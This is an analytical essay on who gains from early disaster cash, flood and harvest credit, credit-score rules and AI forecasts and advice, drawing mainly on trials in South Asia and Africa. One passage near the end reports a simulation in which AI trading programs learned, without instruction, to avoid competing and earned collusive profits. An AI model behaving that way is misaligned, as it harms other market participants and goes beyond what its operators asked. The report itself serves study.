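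A few weeks after the flood, when only the early groups had received money, their food consumption score was 1.1 points (2.4%) higher than the other groups'. This score measures how often a household eats different types of food, with more weight on nutritious ones. The early households also cut back on meals less often and were more satisfied with their lives. In Bangladesh, they had borrowed $9 less and saved $3 more. In Nepal, the World Food Programme reports that 25% fewer early households relied on borrowing food.

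That first survey compared people who had cash with people still waiting for it, so it would have favoured the early groups even if timing made no difference in the long run. The argument for paying early depends more on the later finding that the other groups caught up once they were paid, but did not overtake the early groups. Christian and colleagues conclude that the early groups were better off for some weeks and lost nothing in return.

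The surveys could have missed a short-lived boost from the later payment. In Nepal, interviewers visited the early group about a month after it was paid, but waited about a month and a half after the later group was paid. The Bangladesh comparison is fairer because interviewers waited about two weeks after each payment. There, the early group's food score was still 1.2 points higher in the second survey, though that difference could be due to chance.

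The early payments in Nepal began two days after the water peaked, so the results there are also not evidence about preparing for a flood. Only the Bangladesh payments arrived before the peak, by about two days.

A trial in north-east Nigeria paid people much further ahead. In 2022, the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, gave about $400 each to 1,450 households in six communities, half in late July and half in November. *Anticipatory cash transfer for climate resilience* (Balana, Adeyanju and colleagues, 2023) reports that the early group took slightly more steps to prepare for the flood, and 57% spent some of the money on productive assets such as tools, compared with 44% of the later group. In December, the two groups ate about equally well.

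The International Rescue Committee's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* (2023) makes the stronger claim that early payment also made people less likely to skip meals, sell livestock or go into debt. Pople and Coll-Black (2024) repeat this claim in *Adaptive Social Protection to Support Poor and Vulnerable People*. But Balana and colleagues report no average effect of this kind. In their raw figures, 59% of the early group counted as food secure on an index of how people cope with food shortages, compared with 64% of the later group. Interviewers visited only about a month after the later group had received $400, so the comparison is weak evidence of how either group coped during the flood.

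The Nigerian trial did compare households by wealth. Balana and colleagues divided them into fifths and found little sign that the effects varied. However, the results are consistent with early payment raising the food score by anywhere from 2 points less to 9 points more for the richest fifth than for the poorest.

Droughts develop slowly, which leaves more time to act. In Niger, a government programme used satellite data to detect a drought and pay people before the lean season, when food is scarcest. *The Earlier the Better* (Pople, Premand and colleagues, 2025) compared this with the usual payments during the lean season. Pople and Coll-Black report that consumption before the lean season was 17.6% higher in the early group, when again only that group had been paid. Some of the benefit lasted into the lean season and then disappeared. The "early" payments were about three months late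 because the government had not enrolled people or signed contracts with payment companies in advance.

### The cost of a false alarm

Paying early sends some money to people who are never flooded, and these trials leave out that cost. In Nepal and Bangladesh, WFP chose both groups before the flood, so the group paid later didn't benefit from better targeting.

Suppose a payment is worth 130 to a flooded family if it comes early and 100 if it comes late. It is worth 60 to a poor family that is not flooded. An agency that waits can pay only flooded families, so each payment is worth 100. If the agency acts on a forecast and a share $q$ of the families it pays are then flooded, each payment is worth an average of

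$$130q+60(1-q)=60+70q.$$

This is above 100 only if $q$ exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. If unflooded families are nearly as poor as flooded ones and value the money at 90, acting early is better once $q$ is above 25%. A less accurate forecast is therefore enough to justify acting early when the unflooded families who receive money are also poor.

By 2023, aid agencies had plans to act on forecasts in 47 countries, covering 10.9 million people, according to Pople and Coll-Black. The Jamuna is one of the easier places to act on forecasts because it is a large river with good upstream measurements. Flash floods and cyclones are much harder to predict.

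### A promise of credit after a flood

A lender can promise help before the season starts, whereas an aid agency has to act within days of a forecast. Lane (2024), in *Adapting to Climate Risk With Guaranteed Credit*, tested such a promise in Bangladesh with BRAC, a large organisation that lends to poor people. Randomly chosen farmers learned that they could take an emergency loan if a flood hit.

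J-PAL's *Protecting Agricultural Households Against Floods Through Flexible Microfinance in Bangladesh* describes an emergency loan of up to half the size of a client's last approved loan, available even if the client still owed money on that earlier loan. The trial covered 200 BRAC branches. Households guaranteed access to the emergency loan made more profitable investments, and Lane found that floods hurt them less.

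The promise of a loan or an insurance payout can change what farmers plant even in years when they don't use it. Suppose a family needs 80 to eat. A safe crop always earns 100, while a riskier one earns 150 in a normal year and 60 in a flood, which comes one year in five. The riskier crop earns 132 on average, but the family can't choose it because a flood would leave them hungry. If they can borrow 30 after a flood and repay 36 later, they can plant the riskier crop every year and average 130.8 after interest, even though they borrow only in flood years. The insurance in Telangana encouraged optimistic farmers to plant more for a similar reason.

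BRAC decided who would get this help with flood risk by predicting who would repay. It offered the guarantee only to existing clients whose credit score was above a cut-off, which was about 40% of borrowers. Among them, those who had borrowed more in the past could also borrow more after a flood.

Lane, in *Emergency loans promote climate change adaptation*, reports no harm to other people and higher profits for the lender. The loans could still have widened the gap between clients above the score cut-off and everyone below it. The trial can't show whether people with lower scores would have gained as much. They might have had more to gain from borrowing in an emergency, but also more trouble repaying.

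### Loans that let farmers wait for a better price

Many Kenyan farmers lack the money to wait for higher prices, so they sell maize just after the harvest, when it is cheap, and buy it back months later, when it is expensive. Prices follow this pattern regularly, so a better forecast would add little.

In a field experiment reported in *Sell Low and Buy High*, Burke, Bergquist and Miguel (2018) gave farmers loans at the right time of year. Farmers with loans bought maize at lower prices and sold it at higher ones, which raised their revenue and earned a 29% return on the investment. The researchers also offered loans to more farmers in some places than in others, and found that the loans significantly affected seasonal price swings in local markets and that this changed how much each borrower gained.

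Suppose a bag of maize sells for 20 at harvest and 30 later. A farmer who needs 100 right away has to sell five bags at harvest. With a loan of 100 that costs 10 in interest, the farmer can wait, sell the same five bags later for 150, and end up 40 better off.

Now suppose many neighbours also get loans and store their maize. Less maize is then sold at harvest and more later, so the harvest price rises to 22 and the later price falls to 28.

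| Income from five bags, after interest | No loans in the area | One farmer has a loan | Many farmers have loans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farmer with a loan | — | 140 | 130 |
| Farmer without a loan | 100 | 100 | 110 |

When many people have loans instead of just one, the borrower's gain falls from 40 to 30, while a neighbour who never borrowed gains 10. The gap between the two farmers' sales income therefore halves, from 40 to 20. If the neighbour also buys three bags later in the year, the lower price saves another 6.

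A researcher who compared borrowers with neighbours in the same market would find a gain of only 20, although borrowers were 30 better off, and would miss the neighbours' gain. Burke and colleagues warn that ignoring price effects could lead researchers to underestimate how much such loans benefit society.

Not everyone gains when prices even out. In this example, a landless family that buys the same amount in both seasons pays the same total, and one that buys mostly at harvest pays more. Similarly, the soy kiosks in Madhya Pradesh raised the prices received by farmers who never used them, at the expense of soy buyers.

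### Explaining the forecast to farmers in Zimbabwe

Zimbabwe's communal farmers had good reason to want clearer forecasts after the exaggerated drought warnings of 1997. Patt, Suarez and Gwata (2005), in *Effects of seasonal climate forecasts and participatory workshops among subsistence farmers in Zimbabwe*, studied whether short workshops could help by having farmers discuss the forecast and how they might respond, instead of only hearing it on the radio or from others.

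Farmers who attended were significantly more likely to use the forecast than those who had heard it in other ways. Over two years, farmers who said they had changed their methods because of a forecast had significantly better harvests, compared with their own usual harvest.

The first of these two findings is more convincing. Attendance was not purely random, so the farmers who came may already have been more interested in forecasts. But a workshop could plausibly change how people understand a probability, and the farmers were asked directly whether they had used the forecast.

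The result on harvests has a further problem, because farmers chose whether to act on the forecast. Comparing each farmer's harvest with that farmer's usual one accounts for lasting advantages such as good soil, but not for changes in a farmer's circumstances. Suppose a farmer's son sends money home from the city. The farmer buys better seed, plants a different variety in response to the forecast, and has a good harvest. The comparison would count the whole improvement as an effect of the forecast, even though the better seed may have caused some or all of it.

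A workshop doesn't provide seed or oxen, so better explanations could widen the gap within a village if only farmers who already have these can follow the advice. The researchers compared people who used forecasts with people who did not, which doesn't show whether poorer farmers caught up. Randomly inviting some farmers and comparing all of them, including those who didn't attend, with the farmers who weren't invited would give a clearer answer.

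### Deleting records of default in Chile

The loans and workshops help people make better decisions. Another approach is to restrict what lenders can know, as Chile did in 2012 when it made credit bureaus stop reporting many people's past defaults. *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2018) used bank records to study what happened.

Without the records, lenders could no longer distinguish many people who had defaulted from similar people who had not. The researchers used machine learning to estimate how this changed each person's predicted risk. People whose predicted risk dropped then borrowed more, while those whose predicted risk increased borrowed less, and total borrowing went down.

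Much of the effect of deletion was a transfer between groups of poor borrowers, so the losers were not mainly rich. Deletion lowered predicted risk most for poorer people with little borrowing history who had defaulted, and raised it most for similar people who had not. Lenders know less about people with little history, so losing one piece of information changes their risk predictions more.

In the earlier lending example, a successful business returns 130 and lenders need 105 back on each loan of 100. Suppose 80 people have no default on record and repay 95% of the time, while 20 have a default and repay 75% of the time.

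| | Interest rate with records | Interest rate without | Average gain with records | Average gain without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 people with no default | 10.5% | 15.4% | 18.5 | 13.9 |
| 20 people with a default | Refused | 15.4% | 0 | 11.0 |

Deletion gives 20 people access to credit, and the other 80 pay for it through a higher interest rate. The total gain falls from 1,480 to 1,330 because the 20 new businesses cost 105 each and return only 97.5 on average. But the gap in average gain between the groups shrinks from 18.5 to 2.9, and someone who cares mostly about that gap might accept the loss. If more than 20 of the 80 stopped borrowing because of the higher rate, total borrowing would also fall, as it did in Chile.

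The Chilean study identifies winners and losers better than most because it tracked actual borrowing by both. It is less conclusive than a randomised trial because its results depend on the assumption that borrowing by the two groups would have changed in similar ways without the deletion.

### Different cut-offs for lower-income areas

A regulator could change how lenders use the information without changing the information itself. *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, 2022) examined what would happen if lenders used a lower cut-off for people in lower-income areas.

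With a single cut-off, models correctly identified a smaller share of reliable borrowers in these areas than elsewhere. Separate cut-offs could greatly reduce this gap but would also approve more people who go on to default. This trade-off improved when lenders adopted a more accurate model at the same time.

Suppose 100 people apply from a lower-income area, and 70 of them would repay. With the usual cut-off, the lender approves 42 of the 70 and 6 of the other 30. A lower cut-off raises these numbers to 56 and 14. The share of people who would repay and get a loan rises from 60% to 80% of the 70, but 8 more people default. If the lender earns 15 on each good loan and loses 100 on each bad one, the change costs it 590.

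A more accurate model might find the same 56 reliable borrowers and approve only 9 of the others. Using it with the lower cut-off would leave the lender 90 worse off than using the old model with the usual cut-off. Better prediction makes the fairer rule cheaper here, but the lender would have little reason to lower the cut-off without pressure or payment.

The study measured a gap between areas, but only in simulated decisions. It does not show how lenders would change their interest rates or whether the extra borrowers would be better off.

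### Which evidence is strongest?

| Rank | Intervention | Main evidence | Was a gap between groups measured? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cash early in a disaster | Randomised trials in four countries | By wealth in Nigeria, but imprecisely |
| 2 | Harvest-time loans in Kenya | Randomised trial that also measured local prices | Between farmers with and without loans |
| 3 | Guaranteed credit in Bangladesh | Randomised trial with one lender | No comparison with clients below the cut-off |
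| 4 | Deleting default records in Chile | Real borrowing before and after a national change | Between borrowers who gained and lost |
| 5 | Workshops in Zimbabwe | Farmers who attended compared with others | Not between richer and poorer farmers |
| 6 | Separate lending cut-offs | Simulation using credit data | Between areas, in simulated approvals |

The interventions are ranked by the strength of the evidence for cause and effect, not by how much good they did. Early cash ranks first because several trials found short-term gains, though these were small and mostly faded within months. There is weaker evidence that cash is more useful before a flood than just after it. The second and third interventions rank close together. The Kenyan trial has the advantage of measuring changes in prices, which affect people who never got a loan.

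### Better predictions or more help?

A government with a limited budget often has to choose between identifying more accurately whom to help and helping more people. In *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Perdomo (2024) worked out conditions under which expanding access to a programme raises welfare more than improving its predictions.

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, apply the question to programmes that aim to help the people in most need. In their model, each person has an outcome $y$, such as future income, and the government has a prediction $\hat y$. It can help a share $\alpha$ of the population and picks those with the lowest predictions. Success is the share of the worst-off group that it reaches:

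$$V=\Pr(\hat y \text{ is in the lowest } \alpha \mid y \text{ is in the lowest } \beta).$$

Here $\beta$ is the size of the worst-off group. $R^2$ measures accuracy as the share of the variation in outcomes that the prediction explains. The researchers compare how much $V$ rises after a small increase in capacity $\alpha$ with how much it rises after a small increase in $R^2$.

The main result is that better prediction is most valuable when there is almost no predictive information or when the model is already very good. The first useful information is a big improvement on choosing people at random, and the last improvements catch people the model still misses. Between these stages, extra capacity usually helps more than better prediction.

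The table shows this for a government that wants to reach the worst-off fifth of the population and can help a fifth of the population. It assumes that outcomes and predictions follow a bell curve.

| $R^2$ now | Share of worst-off reached | After raising $R^2$ by 5 points | After raising capacity by 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20% | 29% | 25% |
| 25% | 44% | 46% | 51% |
| 95% | 87% | 100% | 95% |

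In the middle row, 5 points of capacity produce about 2.6 times the gain of 5 points of accuracy, so capacity is the better purchase unless those 5 points cost more than about 2.6 times as much.

Whether it is cheaper to improve the model or to help more people depends heavily on the size of the programme. Suppose it costs $1 million to raise the model's $R^2$ from 25% to 30%, however many people it covers, and $50 to help each extra person. In a district of 100,000 people, helping another 5% of the population costs $250,000, so the government should help more people. In a country of 10 million, helping another 5% costs $25 million, and improving the model reaches more of the worst-off for each dollar. It can do this only because the government already has the money to help 2 million people.

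## Who is likely to gain from AI prediction

Whether a government should buy better predictions or help more people depends on what predictions cost, and AI is making some of them very cheap. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb treat AI as a fall in the price of prediction. When coffee gets cheaper, people drink more of it and also want more sugar. They argue that cheap prediction similarly raises the value of its complements, the things people combine with it, such as data, judgement and the ability to act.

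The argument can be extended to inequality in four steps:

1. AI makes prediction cheap.
2. Cheap prediction makes its complements more valuable.
3. Some people own far more of these complements than others.
4. The people who own them will therefore gain most.

### Testing the argument

AI can make weather forecasts cheaper to produce. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) says that traditional weather models may need hundreds of millions of dollars of infrastructure, whereas some AI models run on a desktop computer. But the cheaper forecasts may not be accurate. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, tested how well six AI models and one physics-based model predict when the monsoon reaches different parts of India. Up to 15 days ahead,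 most models were more accurate than the historical average date, with errors about two days smaller in central India. At 16–30 days, most were only as accurate as the average date or less accurate. The researchers also needed decades of rain-gauge records to test the models, and AI has not made those records cheaper to collect.

The second step is true of some resources but not others. In the two-farmer example, the loan complements the forecast because it is worth nothing to farmer B without a forecast and 36 with one that is 90% accurate. Growing cotton and millet together is a substitute for the forecast. It adds 5 to farmer A's average income without a forecast but nothing with the 90% accurate one, because A then does better by choosing one crop each season. Irrigation may also partly replace a rain forecast, so a large irrigated farm could gain less from AI rain forecasts than a smaller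 farm that relies on rain.

The third step clearly holds for land and credit, but governments can change who has the means to act, for example by sending cash when a flood is forecast.

The fourth step depends on bargaining power. Suppose many tenants like A compete for a few fields, and each could earn 60 elsewhere. Without a forecast, a field brings in 110, so the landowner can charge a rent of 50. With a free 90% forecast, the field brings in 141 and the rent can rise to 81, so the tenants still end up with 60 even though they are the ones using the forecast.

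A tenant who can grow only millet cannot use the forecast and ends up worse off because of it. This tenant used to keep 50 after rent. At the new rent, millet leaves only 19, so the tenant gives up the field and earns 40 elsewhere, 10 less than before. If fields were plentiful and landowners competed for tenants, the rent would not rise and tenants like A would keep the whole gain of 31.

### Will the best predictions be public?

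The best predictions of farm weather may well be public, which would make the argument less worrying than if they were private. Five of the six AI models that Masiwal and colleagues tested were open. The sixth, FuXi-S2S, had only three years of public forecasts from outside its training period, too few for a reliable test. That gives governments a practical reason to prefer open models, which they can check against their own rainfall records before sending forecasts to farmers.

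The economics also favour public forecasts. The Innovation Commission argues that private firms struggle to sell forecast subscriptions to farmers, because farmers share the forecasts with their neighbours. But firms do sell forecasts to agribusinesses, so a large crop buyer could still have a better forecast than the farmers it bargains with.

Two other kinds of prediction are likely to stay private. One depends on data that a company holds about its customers, such as past purchases or repayments. The other is worth money only while few people have it. A trader who can predict next week's maize price loses that advantage by publishing the forecast, whereas a farmer who knows when the rains will come usually loses little if the neighbours know too.

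### How India's AI forecast worked

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers, in what is probably the largest test so far of free AI prediction for people with limited means. Aitken and colleagues explain how they built the forecast, which combined three sources of information:

- NeuralGCM, a Google model that is part physics and part neural network, predicted rainfall.
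- AIFS, a model from ECMWF that learned entirely from past data, also predicted rainfall.
- More than a century of Indian rain-gauge records gave the chance that the monsoon would start in each coming week, given that it had not started yet.

A statistical model, fitted to past seasons, combined the AI models' forecasts with historical records to estimate the probability that the monsoon would start in each of the next four weeks, or later. It could give more weight to the AI models for next week's rain and to the historical records for rain a month away.

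Farmers need to know when lasting rain will begin, so the researchers did not count a wet spell as the start of the monsoon if a ten-day dry spell followed within 30 days. To predict such a start 15 days ahead, a model would have to forecast rain 45 days ahead, which current AI models cannot do well enough. The blend used the historical records here too, giving less weight to wet spells predicted at times of year when early rain often stops.

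The forecasters sent probabilities because the right advice depends on what a farmer can afford to lose. Suppose that planting now instead of waiting gains a farmer 40 if the rains continue. If they stop, a farmer with a well loses 20 and a family without one loses 160. With a 30% chance that the rains will stop, planting now is worth an average of

$$0.7\times 40-0.3\times 20=22$$

to the farmer with the well, and

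$$0.7\times 40-0.3\times 160=-20$$

to the family. Advising everyone to plant would hurt the family, and advising everyone to wait would cost the other farmer 22. If both understand the probability, each can make the right choice. But the farmer with the well still gains more, because a probability does not irrigate a field.

### How accurate was it?

The table shows how much the blend improved on a simple forecast based on historical dates, for predictions up to four weeks ahead.

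| Measure | 2000–2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score | 5–10% better | About 20% better |
| Ranked probability score | 20–25% better | About 20% better |
| AUC | 3–5 points higher | 20 points higher |

The Brier score is based on the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. The ranked probability score also gives partial credit to a forecast that is off by only a week. The AUC measures ranking, and researchers also use it for credit scores.

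The 2025 results look better partly because the simple forecast did badly that year. The monsoon reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks. The blend was about as accurate as in a normal year, but past monsoons were an unusually poor guide. Anyone who expected the early rains to keep moving north at the normal pace could have planted too soon.

A fairer comparison is with a farmer who knows when the rains usually start and can see that they have not started yet. The blend's Brier score was about 15% better than that farmer's for forecasts one week ahead in 2000–2024. The advantage shrank for forecasts further ahead but lasted out to four weeks, compared with only three in a separate test on 1965–1978.

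The researchers divided the country into squares of about 200 kilometres, and 28 of these received forecasts. In seven of the 28, the lasting rains had begun before the first message went out. Aitken and colleagues left these seven squares out of the accuracy scores, which is reasonable when judging the model, but farmers there could not use the forecast to plan.

### How many farmers changed their plans?

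*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026), from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, reports that 31–52% of farmers surveyed in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar changed their planting decisions because of the forecasts. Most who did so adjusted how they prepared the land, when they sowed, or which crops and inputs they chose.

*Scaling Insights* reports a much higher figure from an earlier and smaller programme. Precision Development (PxD), the non-profit that designed and tested the messages, surveyed 339 farmers after a 2024 pilot. Of these, 90% thought the forecasts helped them make better planting decisions, while 39% used them to decide when to plant and 30% to decide what to grow. Farmers can find a forecast helpful without changing their plans, and the shares who used the 2024 forecast for a particular decision are close to the lower end of the government's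 range. The two surveys therefore differ less than the 90% figure suggests.

Neither survey shows how many farmers would have changed their plans without a forecast. If 30% of farmers would have reported a change even without one, the 2025 forecasts changed the plans of only 1–22% of farmers. The interviewers in Bihar and Madhya Pradesh worked for government farm call centres, so some farmers may also have given the answer they thought the government wanted.

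The surveys provide little evidence about people without land. According to PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, the researchers drew 4,050 farmers in Bihar and 7,275 in Madhya Pradesh from the register of PM-Kisan, a scheme that pays landholding farmers. Most of the intended recipients of the forecast texts came from the same register. A tenant or labourer could still hear the forecast from a neighbour. Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh quoted in the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, said he had passed it on to others nearby. He had also switched to more lucrative crops, which someone without land could not have done.

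### The voice-call trial in Odisha

Researchers could properly measure the effect of the messages in the eastern state of Odisha. The state's phone system could not call every farmer, so the government randomly chose 57 sub-districts, known as blocks, to get recorded voice calls as well as the ministry's texts. Farmers in the other blocks were to get only the texts. PxD reports 61 of these comparison blocks, while the trial's registration lists 60. In August 2025, researchers interviewed 1,007 farmers in the blocks with calls and 1,051 in the others.

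The trial's results do not appear to be public yet. *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)* (Harigaya, 2025) lists crop choice, planting dates and crop damage among the main outcomes. The researchers registered the trial in October, two months after the first survey, so the registration protects less than usual against choosing outcomes after seeing the data. They planned a second survey for February 2026, covering harvests, sales, spending and migration.

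Even a clear result would mainly show what a voice call adds to a text. If the calls make no difference, farmers may have learned all they needed from the texts, or the forecast may have been useless to them. A large effect would also be ambiguous, because the state's list of farmers may differ from the ministry's, and some farmers in the comparison group may not have received a text.

The trial could easily miss a modest effect. If 40% of farmers who get only texts change their plans, and behavior within a block is slightly correlated (0.05), the trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 8 percentage points. The researchers also plan to compare farmers by region and rainfall, but their plan does not mention land or wealth, and without those comparisons the trial will not show whether poorer farmers gained.

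### Did each dollar return more than $100?

Michael Kremer, a Nobel-winning economist who helps run the University of Chicago's forecasting initiative, said the forecasts were "likely generating more than $100 for farmers for each dollar" the government invested. He said this before the researchers had surveyed farmers about the 2025 season. The Innovation Commission discloses that he is also on PxD's board.

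The Innovation Commission puts the total cost in 2025 at about $0.027 per farmer, or roughly $1 million for 38 million people. The claimed hundredfold return would require an average gain of only $2.70 per farmer. If 31–52% of farmers changed their plans because of the forecast, each of them would need to gain about $5 to $9.

Earlier trials make that plausible. The Innovation Commission cites four in which farmers gained between $5 and $141 each, but none tested a monsoon forecast like this one. One in Colombia sent farmers crop prices as well as weather information, and its estimate of $103 saved in labour costs is imprecise. Another in Odisha sent farming advice and raised profits by an average of $4.50 to $13. The $0.027 figure also leaves out the cost of developing the AI models and of collecting a century of rainfall data, though India would have had the data anyway.

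Kremer may well be right, but a high return on a very small cost can still be a small gain. An extra $2.70 would be about 0.3% of average farm profit in the Telangana trial. The ratio also doesn't show who gained. If one farmer in 50 gained $135 and the rest gained nothing, the return would still be a hundredfold.

A second claim, that early forecasts "nearly doubled farmers' annual incomes", is almost certainly wrong. An article in The Hindu, which the University of Chicago reposted, attributes this finding to a study by the university. But the university's main study of such forecasts, the Telangana trial, found no clear rise even in farm profits.

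The press has misreported the Telangana results in other ways. The Deccan Chronicle, citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, wrote that some farmers cut costs by up to a third when the forecast was favourable. In the trial, farmers who got good news spent almost a third more. The newspaper also described the forecasts as AI forecasts from the state's agriculture department, but the trial used a seasonal forecast from the Potsdam Institute.

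### The 2026 El Niño season

India expanded the programme just before a bad season. In March 2026 the government said it would bring the forecasts in-house, according to Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing*. In May the India Meteorological Department (IMD) launched a new system covering 3,196 blocks in 15 states and one union territory, mostly in areas where crops depend on rain. The system gives probabilities every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead, according to Mukherjee (2026) in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*. The minister who launched it put its margin of error at about four days.

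Who gains from the new system may depend on how its forecasts reach farmers. One channel is AgriStack, a government database that gives each farmer an ID linked to land records. Only about a quarter of the 76.3 million IDs it had issued by November 2025 belonged to women. Forecasts sent this way could miss many tenants and women who farm land registered to someone else. But according to LatestLY's *IMD New Monsoon Forecast System*, the government also planned to use television, vegetable markets and rural self-help groups, where anyone could see or hear the forecast.

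On 15 May, IMD predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala by 26 May, but it arrived on 4 June. The Kerala forecast was separate from the new block forecasts, so this error does not show how they performed. Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026), in *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*, point out that about half of India's cultivated land has no irrigation, so a farmer without it who plants too early may have to buy seed again.

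IMD's seasonal forecast was more useful. At the end of May it gave a 60% chance of a deficient monsoon. Rainfall in June was 33% below normal, but the shortfall had narrowed to 24% by 8 July, according to Governance Now's *Centre intensifies preparedness as El Niño threat looms* (2026).

The central government had some warning, but its plans for acting on it were old. *Around 200 districts flagged for El Nino impact* (Shagun, 2026) describes officials rushing in June to update decade-old drought plans for the 150–200 districts at highest risk. Many farmers had to make their planting decisions by then. Moneycontrol Hindi's *El Nino and Monsoon update* (2026) reports that in August the government told parliament it had not given states any district-level assessments of El Niño's likely impact. India can now send a free forecast to tens of millions of farmers within days, but getting them seed,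 water or cash takes much longer.

Other countries may soon face the same problem. *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* says the Chicago researchers are working with Bangladesh, Chile, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria, and plan to add ten more countries in 2026 and 15 in 2027.

### AI advice for people with different skills

The Indian forecasts give farmers a probability, and the farmers decide what to do. AI can also recommend an action, and the results of two studies differ on whether such recommendations help weaker or stronger users more.

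*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that randomly gave small-business owners in Kenya access to an AI mentor, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer their questions over WhatsApp. The mentor helped businesses that had been doing well and hurt those that had been struggling.

Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, found the opposite pattern among taxi drivers in Japan. Software that predicted where passengers would be and suggested a route helped less skilled drivers find passengers faster, but did little for skilled drivers, who already knew where to go.

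The most likely explanation is that the taxi software replaced the skill that weaker drivers lacked, while the mentor's users still needed skill of their own. A driver only has to follow the suggested route, and learns within minutes if it was bad. A shop owner has to ask a useful question, judge whether the answer suits the business, and find the money to act on it. The owner may not discover that advice about prices or stock was bad until months later, after the money has been spent.

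Suppose 60% of an AI's suggestions are good and raise profit by 20, while the rest lower it by 40. An owner who follows all of them loses an average of 4 per suggestion. A more experienced owner who spots and ignores three-quarters of the bad ones gains an average of 8.

| Share of suggestions that are good | Owner who follows everything | Owner who spots three-quarters of the bad ones | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
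| 60% | −4 | 8 | 12 |
| 80% | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Better advice turns the weaker owner's loss into a gain and narrows the gap between the two owners. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably give Kenyan shop owners fewer bad suggestions. But even perfect advice would close the gap completely only if both owners could afford to act on it. A richer owner could still gain more if good suggestions cost money to carry out.

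The Kenyan trial provides stronger evidence because it was randomised, whereas the taxi drivers chose when to switch the software on. Narrowing the gap between more and less skilled drivers also does not necessarily help the poorest, since a less skilled driver may simply be new to the job.

Neither study shows what would happen if everyone used the same AI. If every taxi driver went to the same busy street, some would find no passengers there. Passengers would gain from shorter waits, but the drivers' average gain would shrink, as happened to Ugandan traders when their rivals joined the same matching service.

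### AI prediction held by firms

The people affected by a firm's prediction may never see it. Investing is the simplest case, because much of a trader's profit from a better short-term price prediction comes from whoever is on the other side of the trade. Competition between traders should gradually eliminate this profit, but may not if their software learns to avoid competing.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market with AI traders in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. The trading programs learned by trial and error to avoid competing aggressively, and so earned more than they would have under competition, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate. Prices also became less informative, so people who rely on market prices would lose too. The simulation does not measure who has gained in real markets.

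The evidence on prices in shops and petrol stations is better because it comes from real sales. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany after pricing software became widely available. Profit margins rose at stations with nearby competitors but not at those with none. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both used the software. Drivers at those stations therefore paid more, even if they had never heard of the software. The researchers inferred which stations used the software from sudden changes in how stations set prices, and they did not compare richer and poorer drivers.

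Software that predicts what each customer is willing to pay could have more mixed effects. Suppose a product costs 40 to supply, and five customers would pay up to 100 and another five up to 60. A seller without rivals earns most by charging everyone 100, so the second group buys nothing. If the seller can predict what each person would pay, it will also sell to the second group at just under 60, and nobody is worse off. But if the second group would pay up to 80, the seller would charge everyone 80 without prediction. With prediction, it would charge the first group nearly 100, so they would lose almost 20 each, while the second group would gain almost nothing. As with credit scores, the effect depends on what the firm was doing before. If sellers compete, the better-informed ones may have to share their gains with customers.

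Better prediction can lead insurers to stop charging everyone the same price. Suppose a flood would cost each household 1,000, and half of them have a 2% yearly chance of flooding and half a 10% chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge everyone 60 a year to cover its payouts. Competing insurers with an accurate AI model would charge the low-risk households 20 and the high-risk households 100.

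The higher premium could encourage households at risk to protect themselves. If raising the floor of a house costs 200 and cuts the risk from 10% to 2%, it saves 80 a year in premiums and pays for itself in two and a half years. A family without 200 in savings can't do this, so it keeps paying 100 a year or drops its insurance.

A government can block this effect by fixing the price farmers pay. In India's main crop insurance scheme, farmers pay 2% of the sum insured for food crops grown in the monsoon season, however risky the season looks, and the government pays the rest of the premium. A better drought forecast therefore doesn't make insurance more expensive for the farmer. But if farmers can sign up after hearing the forecast, more of them will do so before bad seasons, and taxpayers will bear the cost.

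### When to expect wider or narrower gaps

The table turns these arguments into predictions that researchers could test.

| Feature of the AI prediction | Likely effect | What would count against this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone can get it free, and acting on it costs little | Narrower gap between users | In a trial, better-off users gain proportionately more |
| Acting on it needs cash, land or credit | Wider absolute gap | Poor users without extra help gain as much as rich ones |
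| It replaces a skill that weaker users lack | Narrower gap in earnings between workers | Skilled workers gain more than unskilled ones |
| It gives open-ended advice that is sometimes bad | Wider gap, and losses for some weaker users | Weaker users gain as much with the same advice |
| It raises earnings from land that many tenants want | Landowners gain, and some tenants are worse off | Rents do not rise where tenants start using forecasts |
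| Firms use it to price individual risk | People with high predicted risk are worse off if they previously shared a price | They pay no more, and just as many keep their cover |
| Firms with few competitors use it to set prices | Higher profits, and absolute harm to many customers | Margins do not rise after several rivals adopt it |

Some uses of AI have more than one of these features. India's monsoon forecast arrives free by text message, and a farmer can delay sowing by a week at little cost, which should help narrow the gap between richer and poorer farmers. But switching to a more profitable crop takes seed and cash, so the same forecast could widen the gap when farmers choose what to plant. A trial that measured only average income might miss both effects. Researchers in Odisha could look for them by using their second survey to compare farmers with more and less land, separately for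 sowing dates and crop choices. They could also ask tenants whether their rent had gone up.
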